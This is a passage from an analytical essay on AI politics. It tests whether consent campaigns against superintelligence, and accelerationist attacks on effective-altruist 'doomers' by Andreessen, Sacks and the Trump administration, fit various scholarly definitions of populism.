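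John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, says that AI safety consists of islands and needs "an ocean to connect" them. But his own record also supports Leicht. The Center for AI Safety hired him to lead its public engagement and parted with him about two weeks later, when clips emerged of him saying that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He later said he regretted the language.

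Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and co-founded a program for AI safety video makers, has a different objection. He doubts that a field in which people of color have no voice can find solutions that benefit them. His objection applies the demand for consent to the safety advocates themselves, and Leicht's strategy of relying on experts and narrow groups doesn't really answer it. He told Transformer that there was a "huge epistemic gap" between insiders and everyone else, and that he had no solution to it.

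Suppose a coalition has 100 supporters, of whom 40 care most about jobs, 30 about children, 20 about data centers and 10 about extinction. The 10 could not frighten a legislator by themselves, which is McCoy's point. But if the government passed good laws on jobs and children, 70 of the 100 might stop campaigning, much as the Chartists' supporters did. The 10 would then have spent years on other people's causes and have only 20 allies left. Something similar may have begun on a small scale in Florida, where the governor told state agencies in March 2026 to work with the Future of Life Institute on protecting families from AI companion apps, which helps with one demand in the chain but not with superintelligence.

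Humans in Control, a cross-partisan group founded in January 2026, is trying to become popular without losing its purpose. It wants AI safeguards to matter in the 2028 election, but it has only three principles and one fixed long-term goal, a verifiable international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control. If it attracts many members while keeping that goal, Leicht's argument will look weaker.

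### Whether Laclau's definition covers everything

Laclau's theory seems too broad to be useful, as Sun's definition was. Most mass politics brings different demands together against a common opponent. The American Declaration of Independence, for example, is largely a list of separate grievances against one king. Under Laclau's theory, accelerationists such as Marc Andreessen can also count as populists.

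Laclau accepts most of this. "There is no political intervention which is not populistic to some extent," he writes. Even Margaret Thatcher, who presented the market as a cure for social division, ended up denouncing people on social security as parasites. Laclau admits that his theory blurs what the word "populism" refers to, but he defends it by arguing that populism comes in degrees. A movement that links many demands and divides society in two is very populist, while a government department that deals with one complaint at a time is hardly populist.

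This scale is useful for comparing the campaigns. The Statement is near the bottom, the Declaration is higher, and Kremer's speeches about data centers and bribed politicians are higher still. But the scale measures only a movement's form, not its aims, a problem that *Left Populism on Trial* calls "hyperformalism". A campaign for clean water and a campaign to expel a minority could get the same score, so a high score can't show that a movement is dangerous.

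Laclau also has a stricter condition, which would exclude many movements. A populist people must be a *plebs*, the underprivileged, who claim to be "the only legitimate *populus*", or body of citizens. This is close to Müller's test, though Laclau doesn't treat the claim as a vice. The Declaration probably doesn't meet Laclau's condition, because its endorsers include the billionaire Richard Branson and it calls for powerful companies to be accountable without denying that their owners are citizens. The coalition is therefore populist in Laclau's loose sense, as is the American Revolution, but probably not in his strict one.

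### Leaders and manners

Kurt Weyland, a political scientist who studies Latin America, proposed a much narrower definition in 2001. He defines populism as a strategy by which a personal leader seeks or exercises government power, relying on direct support from large numbers of mostly unorganized followers. The leader's beliefs don't matter. A party boss who depends on local branches and affiliated unions isn't a populist by this definition, however much the boss talks about the people.

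Benjamin Moffitt's *The Global Rise of Populism* (2016) defines populism as a political style in which the speaker appeals to the people against the elite, dramatizes a crisis, and shows "bad manners", such as slang, insults and a disregard for how politicians are supposed to behave.

| Campaign or speaker | Weyland's strategic definition | Moffitt's stylistic definition |
|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | No | No |
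| Pro-Human Declaration | No | Partly |
| Bernie Sanders | Partly | Partly |
| Amy Kremer | No | Yes |
| Joe Allen | No | Yes |
| Jim Hightower | No | Yes |

Sanders is the only campaigner who comes near Weyland's definition. He has run for president twice, and millions of people follow him rather than any party. But unions and progressive groups have organized many of his supporters, and he is asking Congress for a law rather than asking voters to put him in charge of AI. Kremer leads a movement, but she isn't seeking office, and many of the protesters hardly know who she is. Donald Trump fits the definition much better than any of the campaigners, and according to *AI loses a Dallas debate* (Smith, 2026), he has said that opponents of data centers want to be "backwards and poor".

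That debate is also the clearest case of the populist style Moffitt describes. Allen called the software in data centers "algorithmic immigrants" who were "out of control". He complained that billionaires made decisions for people like him and "we were not consulted", and said the only solution was "big daddy gummint". His opponent, the venture capitalist Joe Lonsdale, was no more polite, and compared complaints about AI to "Black Lives Matter hysteria". Aguirre made the same complaint about consultation in the press release for the Statement, so whether a demand for consent is populist in style depends on who makes it.

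Kremer told Transformer that the technology companies have "bought off everybody they possibly can", but that "what they cannot buy off is the people". This comes closer to the ideational definition than anything in the Declaration, because it describes a corrupt elite and an incorruptible people. She doesn't think the people agree about everything, though, and attributed her group's split to conservatives and liberals disagreeing about Trump and speaking to their supporters differently.

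Crisis is the least useful of Moffitt's three elements for judging these campaigns. He means that populists dramatize a crisis or help to create one. But someone who sincerely expects superintelligence to kill everybody will talk about a crisis whether or not their style is populist, and Altman has talked about one too. The Declaration's preamble warns that humanity faces "a fork in the road", but its principles read more like a draft regulation than a rally speech. Sanders often sounds angry, but much of what he says about AI is policy proposals and other people's predictions.

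### Whether populism is a fault

Calling the campaigns populist is a criticism only if populism is bad, and Chantal Mouffe, a Belgian political theorist who worked with Laclau for decades, thinks it need not be. In *For a Left Populism* (2018), she argues that when the main parties agree on the essentials, voters have no real choice and many turn to the far right. She wants the left to respond by building its own chain of demands against the oligarchy. She insists on treating opponents as adversaries with a right to argue their case, not as enemies to destroy.

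Leaving AI companies out of the New Orleans meeting is compatible with this, just as a union can agree on its demands without the employer present, but Sherman's remark about burning down labs is incompatible with it. Mouffe would probably have other doubts about the coalition, since her populism, unlike Bannon's, is explicitly left-wing.

The British political theorist Margaret Canovan also saw some democratic value in populism. In a 1999 essay, "Trust the People!", she described two faces of democracy: a pragmatic one, made up of institutions for settling conflicts peacefully, and a redemptive one, the promise that the people will rule. She argued that populists appear when the institutions seem to have neglected that promise. Campaigners who say that nobody asked the public about superintelligence are appealing to the same promise, and they need institutions to fulfil it.

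Canovan's earlier work divided populism into seven types, a division Laclau criticizes. One type, "politicians' populism", means appealing to the people to build a broad coalition without a shared ideology. Another, "populist democracy", means calling for referendums and more participation. The Declaration resembles the first, and a referendum on superintelligence would be an example of the second. Neither obviously threatens anyone's rights.

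Müller sees populism as a threat because his definition includes anti-pluralism. Nadia Urbinati, a political theorist at Columbia University, is mainly concerned with what populists do in power. In *Me the People* (2019), she argues that a populist leader claims to embody the right people and treats a majority as if it were everyone. Parties, the press and other institutions between the leader and the public then lose influence. She distinguishes populist rule from popular protest, and wrote that Occupy Wall Street used populist language but lacked a leader who wanted to govern.

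These theorists are often judging different things, so they disagree less than they seem to. Laclau would call the pro-human coalition populist because it joins many demands together. Müller and Urbinati's warnings are about leaders who claim to be the people's only voice. A critic who uses Laclau's definition can't condemn the coalition with those warnings without first showing that it has such a leader, and at present it doesn't. That could change by 2028, when Leicht expects a "fairly populist" election. A presidential candidate could adopt the Declaration's demands and tell voters that anyone who opposes those demands is against humanity.

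## Accelerationists who describe safety advocates as the elite

Consent campaigners see billionaires and company executives as the powerful minority. Accelerationists see it as the academics, regulators, philanthropists and AI safety researchers who want to slow the technology down, and who are also unelected. The same four questions apply to the accelerationists' complaint.

### Andreessen's manifesto

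The best-known accelerationist text is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* by Marc Andreessen (2023), whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies. It opens with "We are being lied to" and describes the lie as the claim that technology destroys jobs, harms children and threatens the future. Dozens of short statements of belief about markets, energy and intelligence follow, and then a long list of enemies. Fortune (2023) called the opening "ur-populist", which fairly describes its style. The list of enemies would also count as populist under Laclau's theory, because it joins complaints about nuclear policy, censorship and monopolies into one cause.

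It is harder to say whether the manifesto condemns a corrupt elite, because Andreessen denies it. He writes that "Our enemies are not bad people – but rather bad ideas," and most of the enemies he lists are abstractions. They include stagnation, bureaucracy and the precautionary principle, the idea that people should hold back a technology until they have good reason to think it safe. When he attacks experts, he formally attacks their "worldview", which he calls "delusional, unelected, and unaccountable". But since nobody elects a worldview, the complaint makes sense only if it is about the people who hold it.

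Elsewhere he seems to ignore the disclaimer. He attributes to "our elites" a fashionable wish for fewer people and "more suffering and death", a judgment of character about as harsh as any in Jim Hightower's column. He also says that slowing AI would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and he calls such deaths "a form of murder".

The word "murder" has a serious argument behind it, because people would die during a delay if AI would have saved them. But the same reasoning applies to deaths from going too fast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year's delay causes one million deaths because cures arrive late, but lowers the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. Among eight billion people, the lower risk saves eight million lives on average. By Andreessen's own standard, refusing to delay would then be the worse crime. Nobody knows the real numbers, so calling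 delay "murder" doesn't settle whether to delay.

The manifesto does not portray the people as virtuous, as a populist would. Andreessen defends markets partly on the ground that they work even when people are neither perfect nor well intentioned, and adds, "have you met people?" He finds virtue mainly in those who build technology, whom he praises under the heading "Becoming Technological Supermen". He is also repelled by the idea of a people with one mind, which populists admire, and quotes the philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche on the Last Man, a timid creature who lives in a herd where everyone wants the same thing.

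Parts of Andreessen's manifesto are more welcoming than its heading about supermen suggests. He believes in humanity "individually and collectively", wants to make everyone rich, and says that anyone with a good attitude and a cheap laptop can contribute. But he doesn't claim, as populists do, that ordinary people already know best. Much of the public fears technology, and he says these people suffer from *ressentiment*, Nietzsche's term for the bitterness of the weak toward the strong, and that optimists must help them out of it.

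Andreessen wants individuals to decide for themselves in markets, where prices combine the choices of people who want different things. That resembles what Rousseau called the will of all. Andreessen doesn't appeal to a general will, and he lists collectivism among his enemies.

He also implicitly answers the demand for public consent with markets, since every sale needs a willing buyer. He cites the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its value and everyone else gets the rest. If that held for superintelligence, most people might gain a great deal. But people can benefit from something they didn't consent to, as when a surgeon operates successfully on a patient who refused. And a sale between two willing people doesn't establish the consent of a third person who bears the risk.

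On the fourth question, Andreessen claims no mandate from the people in the manifesto and invites everyone to join. But he treats disagreement as a symptom, which leaves little room for critics to have good reasons. In this he resembles Müller's Leninists, who also think they understand better than the people, an awkward comparison because he blames many bad ideas on communism. The resemblance is limited, since he also champions free speech and open debate, which Leninist parties suppress.

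The manifesto fits Mudde's description of elitism better than that of populism, even though it attacks elites. Its list of "patron saints" includes Vilfredo Pareto, an Italian sociologist who thought that a minority always rules and that revolutions only replace one elite with another. Pareto would probably have read the manifesto as an attempt by inventors and investors to replace experts as the elite.

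### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks, another venture capitalist, comes closer to populism. In November 2025, about three weeks after the Future of Life Institute released its Statement, Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, posted that Americans' distrust of AI was not organic (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which he described as a network funded by billionaires in the effective altruism movement, and said that their "propaganda money" had reshaped the American debate.

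Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who mapped hundreds of groups that favor strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to it and traced much of their money to a few donors. The donors include Dustin Moskovitz, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive convicted of fraud. By her count, they have put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI, with by far the most coming from Moskovitz's organization, Open Philanthropy. She concluded that the movement was "top down" rather than grassroots.

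Sacks cited the survey as evidence that the money had worked. In it, 83% of people in China saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI, compared with only 39% in the United States.

Open Philanthropy replied that AI had enormous potential for science and growth but also posed unprecedented risks, and that leaders across the political spectrum shared this view. Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the network was "more fragmented and less sinister" than its critics believed. Hundreds of laboratories, nonprofits and blogs may use similar language without coordinating. He added that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the dangers the billionaires talk about.

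### The real people and the people in the polls

Sacks accepts the 39% figure but denies that it shows what Americans really think. This separates the people who answered the survey from a real people who would have answered differently if the donors had left them alone. On this view, only the real people's opinion counts, and pollsters cannot measure it.

Sacks's argument gives him a way to discount any evidence that Americans disagree with him, much as the populists Müller describes explain away lost elections. Sacks didn't say, however, that he alone speaks for Americans.

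Not every claim about manipulation is populist. Tobacco companies did mislead smokers, and a campaigner who says that AI companies' advertising misleads voters may be right. The distinction depends on whether the speaker would accept some unfavorable poll result as genuine. If an accelerationist takes rising fear of AI as proof that propaganda is working, and falling fear as proof that people have seen through it, no poll could count against the theory. A campaigner who blamed advertising for every unfavorable poll would be making the same mistake.

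The accusation can also be elitist. Someone who says a billion dollars fooled the public may mean that sensible people fell for an unusually well-funded trick, or that the public is gullible. Sacks's argument fits either reading, but Andreessen's diagnosis of *ressentiment* is much closer to calling the public gullible.

### The administration's campaign in 2026

In January 2026, Sacks spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos, an annual gathering of business and political leaders. In *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*, Bove (2026) reports that Sacks called the gloomy view of AI a "self-inflicted injury", again cited the 83% and 39% figures, and warned that 1,200 different state laws could make the United States lose its lead. Most of this was an ordinary argument about regulation. He criticized a mistaken policy and a "fit of pessimism" but did not allege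 a plot.

The claim of a plot returned in September, after Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned loudly about AI's dangers and the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon said publicly that he feared the labs were racing toward an AI that would kill everyone. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks suggested someone had "orchestrated" the resignation.

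The AI researcher Ben Goertzel makes a more detailed case in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He argues that Coxon feared AI long before he worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that a network of effective altruists helped him publicize his departure. This may well be true, and it corrects the popular story of a programmer suddenly alarmed by his own work. But people who resign in protest often plan the publicity, and Goertzel grants that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt. He also notes that Coxon reportedly left two months before his shares in the company vested, which makes it less likely that the resignation was a performance.

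Trump went further than Sacks. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that on 14 September he told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, "The whole thing is a hoax." On social media he compared fears of AI to "Russiagate" and to his own impeachments. Calling something a hoax implies that somebody is being deliberately deceptive. His tone later softened. In early November, according to Reuters, he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they did not leave the country far behind China.

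The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Its secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused effective altruists of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission, according to *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). The slogan comes closer to meeting Müller's test than anything in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, because it implies that people who hold a certain philosophy are not fully American. A more charitable reader could say it merely contrasts two doctrines, as Andreessen says his manifesto does. Either way, the contrast is much more serious coming from a government department than from a columnist.

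These officials also attacked an elite while holding power themselves, as Hugo Chávez did. The officials' opponents are rich and well connected but do not control a military.

The most sweeping version of the accusation appeared in a student newspaper, the Stanford Review. Wang (2026), in an investigation titled *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, alleges a "premeditated effort" by political action committees, philanthropies, research nonprofits and advocacy groups to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. Yet nearly every political campaign plans to win public support. Evidence that the groups had hidden who they were or said things they knew to be false would be more damaging.

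Opponents of data centers face a similar charge, except that their alleged backers are foreign governments instead of philanthropists. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) describes a June letter in which a House committee asked the FBI and White House advisers about alleged propaganda by China, Russia and Iran. The letter cited an estimate that opposition campaigns had delayed or obstructed about $45.8 billion of projects in Virginia, but that figure doesn't show how much of the opposition came from abroad. Officials of both parties have backed moratoriums anyway, presumably because their own voters asked for them.

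### Political advertising

Accelerationists have plenty of money for persuasion too. Leading the Future, a pro-AI network of political action committees, began in August 2025 with backing from Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress.

In some advertisements, the network attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company that supplies the US immigration authorities, and said little about AI safety. His work there was likely to upset voters in a Democratic primary. Joe Lonsdale, one of the network's backers, co-founded Palantir. American political groups often attack a candidate on whatever issue will hurt most, but a voter who turned against Bores because of these advertisements wasn't expressing an opinion about AI.

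Safety advocates advertise as well. The Future of Life Institute has its own campaign, and in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Anthropic was therefore paying for political messages in favor of regulation while people connected with another AI company paid for messages against it. If paid persuasion makes public opinion fake, the opinions that the industry's advertisements encourage are fake too, but Sacks applied the idea only to the side he disagreed with.

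### What the funding can explain

The accusation against safety advocates combines several claims, some much better supported than others. A few donors pay for much of the movement, and its members often know one another and are unrepresentative of the public. Forlini cites a 2024 survey in which effective altruists were about 69% male, 75% white and 70% left-leaning, with an average age of 32. Funders can influence which risks researchers study, whatever the researchers' motives. These are good reasons to ask who pays for a report and to look for independent work on the same question.

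It is much harder to show that the money produced the public's distrust. The comparison with China is a poor test because the two countries differ in many other ways, including whether the government controls the press. In the survey Sacks cites, Canadians (40%) and the Dutch (36%) were about as skeptical as Americans. American optimism had also risen by four percentage points since 2022, whereas it should have fallen if propaganda was driving opinion. Sacks said at Davos that optimism was lower in Western countries generally, which suggests a shared cause.

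The sum is also smaller than it sounds. A billion dollars comes to about $4 for each American adult, spread over many years, and it covers research as well as advocacy. According to Scribner, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, which would be strange to count as propaganda against AI. A defender of Sacks could reply that donors don't need to reach every voter if they can reach journalists and officials. That is a reasonable point, but if donors had shaped public opinion this way, the public should have adopted their particular fears. Adelstein says it mostly has not, and he is supported by the Seismic Foundation's survey, in which existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI.

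More recent polling fits the donors' fears better. Forlini reports a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and says that hostility to AI seemed to grow after the administration began its attacks. It is unclear why. The attacks may have publicized the idea that AI could destroy humanity, but the warnings from Altman and Amodei came at about the same time, and warnings from the heads of two leading AI companies would alarm many people who had never heard of effective altruism.

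Even if donors had caused all of the public's concern, the concern could still be justified. As Adelstein says, rich people's agreement about a risk "isn't an argument against it". Drug companies pay for most trials of new medicines, and the medicines often work. A claim's funding is a reason to check it more carefully, but the check has to examine the claim itself.

The accelerationists' better complaint is about accountability. Nobody can vote Moskovitz out, and a slowdown that his grants helped to bring about would affect people who are waiting for a cure. This closely resembles the campaigners' own argument against the companies. But a donor who wants a slowdown has to persuade a legislature to impose one, while a company can build superintelligence unless somebody stops it. The *Statement on Superintelligence* would also give the public a veto, which an elite that wanted to rule without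 the public would be unlikely to demand. The complaint applies more strongly to campaigners who want unelected officials to license AI, and to the researchers whose treaty would give the decision to a council of a few governments.

### Wealthy investors who speak against elites

Sacks has called himself a populist, a claim the journalist George Packer discussed in "The Venture-Capital Populist", a 2026 profile for The Atlantic. In NPR's *How Silicon Valley's new tech right has profited by aligning with MAGA* (2026), Packer says Sacks claimed to side with the working class against the elites, by whom he meant tech executives who gave in to their progressive younger staff. In June 2024, Sacks raised about $12 million for Trump at a fundraiser in his $45 million mansion, on a San Francisco street known as Billionaires' Row. Packer thinks venture capital and populism are incompatible.

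Sacks's wealth and his populism are less incompatible than Packer suggests. Mudde's division between the people and the elite is moral, so a rich person can sincerely believe that he sides with honest workers against a corrupt establishment. Packer's description of the mansion, like the list of effective altruist donors, could lead readers to dismiss a claim because of the wealth behind it, but a speaker's wealth doesn't show that what he says is false. Readers can judge Sacks's criticisms without considering his wealth. In Torenberg's *David Sacks' Intellectual Journey*, for example, he complains that "liberal elites" approved of social media while it inspired populist movements abroad, and changed their minds after Trump won in 2016.

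Sacks's own words are a better reason to doubt his populism. At the White House in March 2025, he thanked Trump for his love of "high IQ people" and said about 30 of them were in the room. According to Packer, he objected on his podcast to the mass immigration of people with average IQs and wanted the country to admit "titans of technology" (possibly Packer's paraphrase) such as Elon Musk and Huang instead. About half of all people have below-average IQs, including about half of the working class he says he stands with. Praise for an intellectual elite is hard to combine with faith in the common sense of ordinary people, though someone can want skilled immigrants without despising anybody.

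Sacks's interests matter for the same reason the donors' do. He invests in technology, and he was shaping the rules for it. He now co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology. Packer says that its 15 members include Andreessen, Huang and Mark Zuckerberg, and perhaps one academic scientist. The council has a link to voters that a philanthropist lacks, since an elected president appointed its members and can dismiss them. But most of the people who voted for Trump did not know that he would appoint Zuckerberg to it.

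Other populists in Trump's coalition don't accept Sacks as one of their own. Walter Russell Mead, writing for the Hudson Institute, quotes Steve Bannon saying "I'm a populist" and refusing to "kowtow to Zuckerberg". Bannon and Sacks both supported Trump and both call themselves populists, but Bannon counts Silicon Valley's billionaires, including Sacks's friends, as part of the ruling elite, along with Wall Street and the parties' donors.

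### Critics on the left

Some people on the left also see warnings about superintelligence as an exercise of elite power, but they count AI companies among the elite. O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities, calls the prophecy of superintelligence "a strategy for power". When executives warn of catastrophe, the discussion moves from warehouse surveillance and polluted neighborhoods to a danger that may never arrive. In O'Sullivan's view, the idea spread because "a well-resourced movement has given it money and access to power". Examples include people with links to effective altruism on a British government taskforce, and Jason Matheny, a former American research official, who advised effective altruists to pick the "low-hanging fruit" in government.

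Sacks and O'Sullivan therefore agree about the money but disagree about whom it serves. Sacks thinks fear of superintelligence is used against the AI industry, while O'Sullivan thinks it helps the industry attract investors and avoid ordinary regulation. O'Sullivan's explanation fits a chief executive who warns of extinction while raising billions to build the technology. It fits the Statement's signatories much less well, because the prohibition they want would ruin those investments. The worry about distraction is reasonable, but campaigners can address superintelligence alongside other problems, and the Pro-Human Declaration listed it with child safety and monopolies.

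O'Sullivan also objects that people who accept superintelligence as inevitable stop asking whether anyone should build it, and let a small group of technologists decide the future. The campaigners make nearly the same complaint. Émile Torres, who wrote the Truthdig essay on consent, is a clearer example of the overlap. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for a family of ideologies that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, which gives great weight to people who will live in the far future. Torres is one of effective altruism's fiercest critics, yet makes the demand for public consent that Sacks's allies attribute to effective altruist money.

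Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, uses the same acronym and adds a lot of moral condemnation. The essay describes billionaire "believers" in a cult of AI who want to replace democracy with rule by oligarchs, and warns that "the kooks are now in power". This description easily meets the test of a corrupt elite. But Maréchal wants to defend the institutions that keep people "safe, healthy, and free", whereas populists usually treat such institutions as obstacles to the people's will.

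The elite is also probably not so united. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) analyzed 14 texts that AI leaders published between 2017 and 2025. The study labeled sentences that expressed or resisted an excessive faith in technology, and scored each text by the difference between the two. The leaders' positions varied widely, and grew further apart after the launch of ChatGPT. Pérez-Urbina also found that leaders often acknowledged a risk only to introduce another technological solution, which gives O'Sullivan's suspicion some support. The study shows that leaders disagree, but 14 texts are too few to show how common each view is.

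The technology writer Faine Greenwood objects that safety researchers are not expert enough, which is almost the opposite of Andreessen's complaint. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, imagines a country that ignores its aviation engineers and pays recent graduates and eccentric bloggers vast sums to study whether superintelligent dogs might grow thumbs and fly drones into people. The joke is unfair to researchers who study existing AI systems. Greenwood wants more credentialed experts in charge, through slow, boring regulation by experienced officials, while Andreessen wants fewer, so "elite" can mean almost opposite things in complaints about the same people.

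### The two sides compared

The table applies the four questions to the main texts and speakers on each side. The entries for Sacks cover his claims about the "Doomer Industrial Complex", and those for Trump cover his remarks of September 2026. "Hinted" means a reader could reasonably find the idea in the words but would have to supply part of it. "No" means only that the words covered here do not contain the idea, and some of the speakers have expressed it on other subjects.

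| Text or speaker | Corrupt elite? | Unitary people? | General will? | Exclusive claim to represent the people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Consent campaigns** | | | | |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | No | No | No | No |
| Press release for the Statement | No | No, though it exaggerates the majority | No | No |
| Bernie Sanders | Yes, for greed | No | No | No |
| Jim Hightower | Yes | Hinted | No | No |
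| Amy Kremer | Yes | Partly: incorruptible, but divided | No | No |
| **Accelerationists** | | | | |
| Andreessen's manifesto | Yes, despite a denial | No | No | No |
| David Sacks | Yes | Hinted: a real public behind the polls | No | Hinted |
| Donald Trump | Yes, for a hoax | No | No | No |
| Department of War | Yes, in Hegseth's remarks | Hinted | No | Hinted: "Americanism" |
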